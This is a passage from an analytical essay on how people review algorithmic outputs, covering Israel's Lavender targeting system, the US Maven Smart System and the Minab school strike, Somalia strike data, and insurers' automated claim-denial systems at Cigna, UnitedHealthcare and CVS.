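Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the two accounts, and notes that the IDF does not seem to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (December 2023) had already reported that the military publicly claimed AI selected many targets in real time while reducing civilian casualties. The remaining dispute is over how people handled the output, and under what rules.

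The army changed its rules for attacks before officers began adopting Lavender's flags wholesale. In December 2024, The New York Times reported on an investigation based on dozens of military records and more than 100 interviews. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* summarises the finding that an order from 1 p.m. on 7 October let mid-ranking officers authorise attacks on low-ranking fighters even if up to 20 civilians might die. The army gave sweeping approval for Lavender about two weeks later.

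The military says critics misunderstand such numbers. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026), it says they determine how senior the approving officer must be, and that this officer can still refuse. It also says the real thresholds were much lower than the film claims, but did not disclose them. The 7 October order fits the military's account of how the numbers work, since it concerned who could approve an attack. But this account does not rebut the testimony, because officers could have treated the power to approve 20 deaths as permission to accept them routinely.

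RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. This places the main fault in people's purpose in using the tools, and much of the testimony supports that view. The army had measured Lavender's mistakes and decided to accept them, rather than overlooking them as people with automation bias do.

One of Abraham's sources gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians, which shows how much the rules matter. Suppose the army strikes 1,000 such houses, killing everyone inside, and 100 of the marked men are themselves civilians. The strikes would kill 10,100 civilians. A reviewer who caught every wrong name would save 1,100 of them, or about 11 percent. Striking only when five other people were in the house, instead of ten, would save 5,000 even if the reviewer caught no wrong names.

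People could also choose poor targets without Lavender. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* relays testimony from former intelligence personnel that the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published in 2026. One of them said that the army brought in reservists with no intelligence experience to look for minor targets, and that someone could become one just by displaying Hamas symbols on Facebook.

The same witnesses described an October 2023 attack on Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas battalion commander in a tunnel under the Jabalia refugee camp. The army knew whom it wanted to kill but not which building he was under, so it bombed several occupied ones. It had estimated about 100 deaths and injuries and referred the decision to the head of the military, who reviewed the strike. The monitoring group Airwars counted at least 126 civilian deaths, including 69 children. Uncertainty about Biari's identity did not contribute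 to those deaths.

That account also conflicts with an earlier denial. The Washington Times (2024) quoted a military spokesman as saying that no strike on a Hamas member had gone ahead with 100 expected civilian casualties.

The software mattered even under permissive rules. The old procedure could handle a few dozen commanders, so an army using it could not have bombed thousands of junior suspects in a few weeks, whatever its limit on civilian deaths. Lavender supplied the names the army needed to apply the new rules on a large scale. The officers who relaxed their checks because Lavender was usually right behaved much like Bainbridge's operators, who stopped watching equipment that had worked well for a long time.

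### New testimony and its limits

Neither side had withdrawn its main claims by autumn 2026. The film *NAZA* added interviews with 24 soldiers, including data scientists who had built targeting algorithms, according to The Nation's *The Clarion Call of “NAZA”*. The soldiers cannot all be counted as witnesses to what B. described, because the interviews cover different subjects, from the identification of suspects to soldiers burning homes, as The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out. The article also criticises the film for offering no independent verification and for not seeking the military's response before its release.

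The film's most widely reported claim comes from a single interviewee, who said commanders had approved a strike that could kill 500 civilians. The military denies ever planning or approving anything close to that. Even if true, the claim shows only what commanders were willing to accept, not that 500 people died.

In September 2026 the IDF objected that nobody could verify who the witnesses were, or even whether they had served. The film-makers say they verified both and that Guardian editors had access to the underlying material. They also say they checked testimony against classified documents and that some of their sources took part in final approvals. Readers cannot check these claims or tell whether any of the 24 also spoke to Abraham in 2024.

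The evidence for permissive rules on civilian deaths is stronger than the evidence for the 20-second check. Haaretz and The New York Times reported on those rules separately from Abraham, and the Times also had military records. The 20-second figure still depends on the account of one officer, B. He is fairly credible on this point because he was admitting to his own conduct and largely defended Lavender, saying he trusted it more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. But he could not have known how long officers elsewhere spent on each name.

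Abraham's sources also disagree about the timing. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. If so, the bombing was almost over when the army gave Lavender its sweeping approval. Another said the army put tens of thousands of marked people into the tracking systems a few weeks into the war, when ground troops entered Gaza. The two may have served in different units, or one may have misremembered.

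RUSI notes that nobody can fully judge such claims without access to the military's systems. A log of approvals could record the threshold on a given day, how long the officer took, whether he opened the raw intelligence, and who reviewed the name after him. Calculating the detection rate would also require knowing who was really a militant. Fabian reports in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’* that the military says it has reviewed hundreds of incidents from the war. If it kept approval logs for those strikes, it could compare them with B.'s account.

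## Records and outcomes of AI-assisted American strikes

Approval logs would be just as useful for judging American strikes, but outsiders cannot see those either. American officials have described their targeting software on the record, and monitoring groups have spent years counting the civilians killed in American strikes. But the military does not publish which strikes the software helped to select, and in at least one case it says it does not know.

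### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that trains algorithms to find objects in drone and satellite images. Google withdrew from it in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes two main products: the algorithms and the Maven Smart System, a single display that combines their detections with other intelligence.

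An algorithm might mark a vehicle in a drone video. The Maven Smart System shows that detection alongside radar, satellite and text data, and staff can move it into a queue of proposed targets. In the 2026 war with Iran, Anthropic's language model Claude also sifted the data for possible targets, according to Lyngaas. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and targeteers (staff who develop targets and plan how to strike them) traditionally all help check a proposal. A commander approves it near the end, and a crew launches the weapon.

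A fixed target such as a naval base can come from a database that analysts compiled years earlier rather than from an algorithm. Maven then helps staff rank it against other sites. The commander sees the ranking, but its value depends on the analysts' entry in the database.

Maven's admirers mostly praise its speed. Vice Admiral Whitworth, who then led the US agency for satellite imagery, said that it could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. He also said that a team of 20 people using it had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If 20 people shared 1,000 targets over a 12-hour shift, they would have about 14 minutes of combined working time for each target, while 2,000 people would have 24 hours. The size of the team that prepared the Iran strikes is not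 public, so this calculation shows only how much a smaller staff can reduce the time available to check each target.

### The scale of the Iran war

The United States hit more than 1,000 Iranian targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. This figure comes from a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It is consistent with what General Michael Kurilla, a former head of US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for the Middle East, told an audience. He claimed that the system he had built there could strike over 1,000 targets every 24 hours.

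Officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry into one of the strikes told Bloomberg that preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in past conflicts and that Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. Their account is better evidence of haste than the pace of the strikes, which was a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds. That pace doesn't measure the time anyone spent on a target, because staff chose the first day's targets beforehand and many people can work at once.

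The later totals are less well sourced. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 3,000 targets in the first days, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The Pentagon reported 13,000 in the first weeks, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Atlantic. In an opinion article, Hudson puts the total at 13,500 strikes and writes that Maven supported almost all of them. If so, researchers have almost no strikes from the war without Maven to compare with the rest.

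### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In March, Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. Iranian state media also use 168, but CNN quoted them as counting only children, while Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026) uses the number for all the civilians killed. Hudson cites Iranian figures from 155 to more than 175.

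The Pentagon has not published a cause for the strike. Members of Congress demanded the inquiry's findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In September, Bloomberg's sources said the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, while a spokesperson said it was still under way. On 22 November, 72news.ru reported that the United States had still given no reason for the strike.

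The latest official finding comes from the UN mission, which reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in Lamerd, where a second strike killed 22 people. On Minab, it said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the report is not binding, and the mission's standard of reasonable grounds is lower than proof.

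Outsiders know about the Pentagon's own inquiry only from officials who spoke anonymously. They said that the school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and that the American target database still classified it as part of the compound. Commercial satellite images suggest that builders had finished separating the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

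An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late, according to The Decoder. People reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its database entry.

Commanders can also ask for target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting.

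Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon teams that provided another check by mapping the civilians around a target and suggesting less dangerous ways to strike it. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. The Intercept (2026) also reported that the Pentagon had sidelined this work and cut its staff in 2025. No one on the remaining team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners chose not to involve the team. Bloomberg's sources did not know whether such a review would have raised doubts about the school.

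### Whether AI played a part

According to the officials, staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. EconoTimes takes this to mean that Maven recommended the school. Bloomberg's wording leaves open whether the software or a person using it made the recommendation. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that nothing published so far establishes that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

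The officials did blame overreliance on AI by some Centcom personnel, who they said expected Maven to point out stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Both accounts could be true. If staff assumed that Maven would warn them about an old entry, and Maven had no such function, the software worked as designed and the staff made an omission error. Skitka's students made the same kind of error when their monitoring aid failed to report an event. But the students had reliable gauges in front of them, and nobody outside the inquiry knows what the people who reviewed Minab had on their screens.

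The strike is a test of human review even if no algorithm made a mistake, because a reviewer is there to reject wrong targets regardless of what caused the error. Ranking software can work perfectly and still place a school near the top of the list if the entry it uses is out of date.

This error was also much easier to find than Lavender's mix-ups over borrowed phones, because a soccer pitch is visible in satellite images. The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old, according to The Decoder. That would date it to about 2019, after the walls, the painted surfaces and the pitch had appeared, so even the old images may have shown that the site was no longer a barracks. A reviewer with a recent photograph and a few minutes might well have stopped the strike, but additional reviewers reading the same database entry would probably have approved it too.

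Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs. The shortage therefore predates both the Iran war and the military's reliance on Maven.

### Strikes with no record of the software

The Pentagon says that people make every lethal decision. Like Hegseth, Admiral Brad Cooper, who now commands Centcom, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to strike and when. This may well be true of every strike in the war, including the one on Minab, but it concerns only who approved the targets. Measuring a detection rate would require knowing, at a minimum, which targets the software proposed.

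On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to identify the targets. One strike, on a parked car in Iraq, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

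When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a Centcom spokesperson first said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said Centcom had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those Moore had described.

The two statements, which Airwars treats as an apparent contradiction, can both be true if the investigators never checked whether AI was used. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found that they cover whether civilians were harmed, not how the military selected the target. Such an investigation would find no sign of AI even if the military had used it.

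Al-Rawi's death also does not show that the software made a mistake, because he was not the target. The car may have been a legitimate target that the attackers should have hit at another time or with another weapon. In that case, the failure was in the later steps, when people estimate the harm to bystanders.

The military could technically record which strikes used AI. Whitworth said in 2025 that his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for intelligence products made with it. If the strike file for each target included that label, a spokesperson could say in minutes whether AI had been used.

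Without such a label, nobody can compare strikes made with the software and strikes made without it. Suppose a military carries out 200 strikes, half of them with AI, and 30 harm civilians. The AI-assisted strikes might account for 20 of those 30 or for only 10. A researcher who sees only the total cannot tell whether the software doubled the risk or halved it.

In one older case, the journalist Katrina Manson did establish that the software had contributed. Her book *Project Maven* revealed that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a farm worker, told the American broadcaster NPR that he lost an arm and his two friends died while they were on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results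 of a second review.

If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat it as hostile. The crew of the Vincennes likewise had an accurate track of an aircraft and wrongly decided that it was a fighter. Better detection gives people more objects to judge, so it can lead to more wrong strikes even when every detection is accurate.

### Somalia before and after Maven

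Since the military does not label its strikes as AI-assisted, outsiders can only compare periods before and after it adopted AI. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 at an air base used by US special forces. The Intercept's version is Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The figures below are from that article, as reported in Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The deaths per strike are calculated from those figures.

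| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum civilian death toll more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

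The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but the rise could also be chance. With numbers this small, a gap that large would appear more than one time in ten even if the underlying risk had not changed.

The most serious rival explanation is a change in the rules. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and the administration loosened this standard. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Shabibi acknowledges all of these changes. Any of them could raise both the number of strikes and the danger of each one, even without the software.

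In a broader study with similar findings, Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism also used Airwars data to examine 884 American and coalition air operations in four countries between 2007 and May 2025. According to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, the group linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm commanders may accept.

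A secret military investigation into a 2018 strike in Somalia that killed a woman and a child, a few months after Maven's arrival, blamed faulty intelligence and rushed targeting by a team whose members considered themselves inexperienced. It still concluded that the strike had complied with the rules of engagement, according to the Mail & Guardian. A rushed, inexperienced team could make the same mistake with or without an algorithm.

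The effect of the higher tempo is harder to separate from Maven's, because one of Maven's purposes was to find more targets faster. If the software led to some of the additional strikes, it contributed to the additional deaths even if each strike was as careful as before. But the looser rules would also have led to more strikes, and the totals combine both effects. A count of civilian harm in the months between the rule change and Maven's arrival might help distinguish them, though it would cover few strikes.

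It is also uncertain how well Maven worked in Somalia. Manson's book puts the first models' detection accuracy below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10 percent. The programme had trained these models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so they may have done better there. The figures also do not show whether the models more often missed vehicles, which is a nuisance to users, or mistook farmers for fighters, which can get people killed.

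The death counts are rough. Airwars collects local reports and grades them. In an archived version of its data, *US Forces in Somalia*, only 37 of 99 alleged incidents had either an admission of responsibility or at least two credible sources. Official figures are no more reliable. US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 and judged two credible, according to a document obtained by The Intercept (2019). The Intercept also found signs that the command might be counting all men of military age as combatants.

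The title of Shabibi's article gives the order of events correctly but suggests a causal link that the figures can't establish. According to the article, it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases. Its more modest conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, fits the data better. The data also can't rule out that Maven made strikes somewhat more accurate than they would have been under the same looser rules without it.

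Repeating the comparison with today's version of Maven would be harder. US Africa Command had announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the start of December, but it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

### The case for greater precision

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". That may be true, but the evidence officials have offered publicly is about speed and staffing. Moore said after the 2024 strikes that the benefit of algorithms is speed.

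A better argument is that software can search far more files than a person can, and the information that could have saved the school in Minab already existed in an analyst's note and in satellite images. Some targeting experts want automatic checks of proposed targets against public services such as Google Maps, with a person examining any mismatch. A Lawfare article blamed the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, not the presence of AI, and argued that the military already has tools that could reduce civilian harm. In his newsletter post *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, benvanroo complains that nobody measures how many deaths such tools would prevent.

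Palantir has since built a function of this kind, which re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, but gave no numbers.

The military could measure the function's value without waiting for another war by running it on the target database as it stood on 27 February. The test would show whether the function flags the school and how many valid targets it flags by mistake. If it flagged 5 percent of 13,000 targets, people would have 650 to examine. At an hour each, about 54 people could finish them in one 12-hour shift.

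The danger is that staff would then stop looking at the other 95 percent. Some people at Centcom already relied on Maven to catch stale intelligence before it had a function for this, and they would have better reason to now.

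## Insurers' internal records of review time

Health insurers time their reviewers. Journalists and Senate investigators have obtained some of the records, which cover far more decisions than the testimony about military targeting. They show how much time reviewers had and what their employers rewarded.

### The matching rule at Cigna

Cigna denies claims in batches with a system it calls PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna recruited in 2010 to find savings, developed it with his team. He told ProPublica and its reporting partner, The Capitol Forum, in 2023 that insurers paid many cheap claims without review because reviewing them cost more than paying them.

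A doctor's bill carries one code for the treatment and another for the diagnosis. If the pair is on the list of accepted matches that Muney's team drew up, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise the software flags the claim, which goes into a batch of denials that a medical director signs electronically. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

PxDx is a matching rule and involves no machine learning. Cigna (2023) said in a press release that the software was not an algorithm either, and Cigna (2025) repeated this in a court filing. In the ordinary sense of the word, a fixed procedure for looking up codes is a very simple algorithm. A medical director who sees only the two codes can only repeat the software's comparison. That would not reveal that a doctor's office had entered the wrong code, or that a patient had a good reason for a test that the list leaves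 out. Van Terheyden's reason was persistent bone pain, which a reviewer could have learned only from his records or his doctor.

A 2014 decision shows why Cigna wanted the review to be so short. Cigna had been paying every claim for a nerve damage test without looking at the file, but it added the test to the list after its staff estimated that PxDx would deny more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna would have lost money by having a doctor read each file.

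### What an average of 1.2 seconds means

According to documents the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, or one minute for a batch of 50. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's denial rejected 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average pace.

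An average over batches does not show how long a doctor spent on a particular claim. A doctor could have signed most batches in ten seconds and studied a few claims properly. But in a total of 100 hours, the doctors could have given four minutes each to at most 1,500 claims, or one in 200, even if they spent no time on the rest. Giving every claim four minutes would have taken 20,000 hours, the full-time work of nearly 60 doctors for two months. Muney said that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

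The average also does not show how many of the denials were wrong. Most may have been right if the list reflects good medicine and doctors' offices enter their codes correctly. According to former Cigna doctors, the spreadsheet counted only denials, so it does not give an agreement rate or show how many flags, if any, the medical directors rejected.

### Cigna's defence

Cigna says the reporting misrepresents a simple process for paying doctors faster. It says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, and automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks. Denials through PxDx make up less than 1 percent of all Cigna's claims. Neither percentage measures how often the software flags claims wrongly. If the 94 percent rate applied to the two months in the documents, the 300,000 denials would be 6 percent of about five million claims.

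Cigna also points out that these reviews happen after treatment, so the harm is mostly financial. It adds that doctors and hospitals in its network should not bill patients for these denials, and that a doctor's office can resubmit a claim with a different diagnosis code and be paid automatically. Resubmission quickly fixes a typing mistake, though the doctor's office has to find the error. It does not help a patient whose diagnosis was coded correctly but is not on the list.

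According to the Becker's article *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, Cigna says that a physician reviews each mismatch individually and receives no more than 50 claims at a time. The batch size matches the former doctor's description, but an average of 1.2 seconds per claim is hard to reconcile with individual review.

Cigna says that it based PxDx largely on Medicare's processes and that other insurers have similar systems. Muney said he had helped build one at UnitedHealthcare. The comparison with Medicare is weaker because, according to ProPublica, Medicare's system automatically stops payment of wrongly coded claims but does not reject claims on medical grounds. In its 2025 court filing, Cigna admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, the kind of decision for which many states require a doctor.

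Cigna says the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and not to its own profits. This is plausible for plans that Cigna only administers on an employer's behalf. Muney, however, was certain that PxDx had increased Cigna's profits, and said it had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars".

### Four minutes per request

Other Cigna reviews did involve opening the file, but the company's records show a different kind of pressure in those reviews. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) is about Debby Day, a medical director at Cigna from 2005 to 2022. Nurses could approve requests themselves, and they sent Day the ones they thought Cigna should deny or were unsure about.

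Cigna gave more than 70 medical directors a monthly dashboard that compared their output. Each type of case had a "handle time", which in early 2022 was four minutes for a prior authorization and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision. Day and other former medical directors understood these times as maximums. Cigna said they were averages of how long its doctors took.

The dashboard also gave each doctor a percentage. Cigna would not explain how it calculated this number, but the reporters found a formula that exactly reproduced 87 percent of the scores and came within two points of all but one of the others:

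score = (number of cases × minutes allotted per case) / minutes worked

A doctor who worked 160 hours in a month and handled only prior authorizations would need to finish 2,400 of them to score 100 percent. A doctor who spent ten minutes on each would score 40 percent. In October 2020, Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70 percent, slightly below the median for medical directors, and told her she could lose her job if she failed. On the same assumptions, a score of 70 percent allows 5.7 minutes per request, or less if the doctor spends part of the month in meetings.

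Day was slow partly because she kept finding mistakes in the nurses' work. One nurse had entered a mother's name instead of that of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Another had recommended denying a neck ultrasound when the patient had an injured hip. In an appeal, Day found that Cigna had refused a test because it thought the patient had a sexually transmitted disease, when the patient had toenail fungus. A reviewer who pasted in the nurse's prepared wording and moved on, a practice some staff called "click and close", would have missed all of these mistakes.

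Correcting a wrong flag took Day extra time and earned her no more credit than approving it. Automation bias cannot explain this pressure, since the flags came from nurses and she distrusted them. She said she asked managers how often appeals overturned medical directors' decisions, and nobody would tell her. The same scoring would discourage even a doctor sceptical of computers from checking a computer's flags. Lijo's model makes a similar prediction about reviewers who bear the burden of checking but few of the consequences of an error.

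Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee and denied that it lets doctors rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. It also said the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate, without saying how. But two other former medical directors, whom the reporters found independently, also said the dashboard showed that Cigna valued speed. In a 2019 email, Day's manager wrote that transaction volume was one of the factors in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna denied that it ties doctors' pay to denials or handle times. Transaction volume is neither of these, but a doctor with fixed hours can raise it only by spending less time on each case.

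The two sides also disagree about whether the speed targets favoured denial. Cigna argued that a doctor in a hurry would approve everything, because a denial requires a letter and a closer look at the records. Another former medical director said that denying was much faster, since the nurse had already written the justification. Cigna could settle this by publishing the average time its doctors took to approve and to deny a claim. If the former medical director is right, speed targets would push reviewers toward accepting flags without anyone telling them to deny care.

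One medical director at Aetna could rule on 10,000 cases a year, according to court testimony that ProPublica cites. Over a 2,000-hour working year, that would leave 12 minutes for each case, rather than four.

### Predicting how long patients need care

Doctors at Cigna had to meet a target for the number of cases they handled. At naviHealth, which manages patients' care after they leave hospital, the target was reportedly a computer's prediction.

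naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, uses data on similar past patients to estimate how many days of care a patient will need. UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum bought naviHealth in 2020, and UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, began moving its Medicare Advantage patients' care to naviHealth in 2021. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS.

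It describes a patient who entered a skilled nursing facility in June 2019. The algorithm predicted 16.6 days of care, and according to the patient's attorney, naviHealth issued a denial on the 17th day. The case illustrates how a predicted length of care can become a limit on it, although a single case could be a coincidence, and this one predates UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth.

Even an accurate forecast of a patient's length of stay is a poor limit on coverage. If the median stay for similar patients were 16.6 days, ending coverage then would be too early for half of them. It would also make the algorithm look more accurate than it is, because patients who had to leave on the predicted day would count as correct predictions. To decide whether a patient can go home, a reviewer needs to know how that patient is recovering. Federal guidance from February 2024 allows insurers to use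 AI to help predict a length of stay, but requires them to base the decision on the individual patient's circumstances. The subcommittee complained that the guidance does not explain how to keep the prediction from influencing that decision.

The subcommittee cites reporting by the health news outlet STAT that UnitedHealthcare's performance goals for reviewers included strictly following the algorithm's recommendations, but it gives no figures for these goals. If the allowed margin were 3 percent, for example, a predicted stay of 16.6 days could vary by only half a day. A case manager with such a goal would have reason to follow the prediction even when the patient was clearly not ready to leave.

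UnitedHealthcare says only human reviewers can issue final denials. It also told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide who could enter a facility. A January 2022 company presentation described care coordinators completing nH Predict "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement", and UnitedHealthcare said the document was in error if it suggested otherwise.

The subcommittee also found that UnitedHealthcare's denials rose sharply around the time naviHealth took over. The table shows the share of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities that each insurer initially denied.

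| Insurer | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate rose ninefold, but it had nearly tripled in 2020, before naviHealth began managing these patients. Humana had worked with naviHealth since 2017, and its rate was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019. Working with naviHealth therefore does not by itself explain high denial rates. The figures also cover denials of admission, whereas the clearest evidence about nH Predict concerns how long patients stayed after admission.

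Human instruction could also raise denials. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat the most seriously ill of these patients, rose from 39.9 percent in 2020 to 61.4 percent in 2022. In late 2021, it held training sessions that stressed how much these hospitals cost. The subcommittee found no evidence about whether predictive software contributed. Part of the rise was probably a return to normal, since the rate had been 57.3 percent in 2019, before Humana relaxed some requirements during the pandemic.

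### How software chooses the cases for review

In July 2026, UnitedHealth's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, repeated the industry's assurance, telling reporters that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care, according to TechTarget. But software does select which requests a person will examine. By the end of 2022, CVS projected that it was automatically approving 76 percent of its Medicare Advantage requests for surgery and other procedures, but only 11 percent of those for admission to a facility and length of stay.

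UnitedHealthcare considered a similar sorting model in 2021. The model divided requests into "auto approved" and "force pended", meaning that staff had to review them. It took account of potential fraud and waste, the staff costs that automatic approval would save, and how often the company already denied the service. The last factor can reinforce itself, because if reviewers deny a service often, the model sends them more requests for it, which gives them more opportunities to deny it.

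Insurers have a good argument that this sorting is harmless, but their own records give reasons to doubt the two conditions it depends on. The argument is that software that can only approve requests cannot add a denial, and every patient whose request it approves avoids the risk of a wrongful one. This works if staff would otherwise have reviewed every request, and if the software does not affect how they judge the ones it holds back.

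When claims are cheap to process, an insurer may examine ones it used to pay without question, as Cigna did with the nerve test. At CVS, prior authorization requests for care after a hospital stay grew by 57.5 percent between 2019 and 2022, while enrolment grew by roughly 40 percent. According to a CVS document from March 2022, the company had put aside a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

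In October 2022, CVS calculated that automatically approving up to 174,000 hospital and facility admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 per admission. It had saved $2.5 billion by denying 225,000 such requests, or about $11,000 per denial. A company that considered only these savings would not approve a request automatically unless it was almost certain that a reviewer would approve it too.

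In 2019, CVS tested a model with two settings, one that maximised savings and one that maximised automatic approvals. The second setting approved more requests that CVS staff thought should have been denied, 2.1 percent compared with 1.5 percent. That difference turned a projected saving of $3.6 million into a loss of more than $400,000. CVS called these approvals "mistakes", but the rate did not count requests that the model held back and a reviewer then wrongly denied. CVS first used the model for admissions in May 2023, and only for skilled nursing facilities.

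Software may also change how reviewers judge requests. When UnitedHealthcare tested its sorting model, reviews became faster and denials increased. The minutes of a company meeting attributed the increase to evidence against the requests that the original reviewers had missed. If so, the software was helping reviewers apply the rules correctly. But denials could also increase if the software drew reviewers' attention to reasons for denial and away from reasons for approval. An independent doctor would have to reread the files to determine which had happened. At the same meeting, staff discussed another tool that pointed reviewers to evidence and cut six to ten minutes from each review. They were told that the tool was never a valid basis for a decision and that the reviewer still had to verify the evidence.

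CVS's reviewers could see notes showing what its software had recommended. The company said it did not direct reviewers to read the notes or base decisions on them, but it did not say it had told reviewers to disregard them. Advice can influence people who are free to ignore it. The pathologists who saw an AI's estimate, for example, shifted their own estimates toward it even when it was poor.

When a borderline request goes to a person, the outcome can depend on which reviewer gets it, as well as on bias. In June 2020, Humana asked seven of its reviewers to judge the same request for a long-term acute care hospital. Four would have denied it and three would have approved it. When qualified people disagree this much, software that sends a request to a reviewer instead of approving it exposes the patient to a substantial risk of denial, even if the reviewer is completely independent of the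 software.

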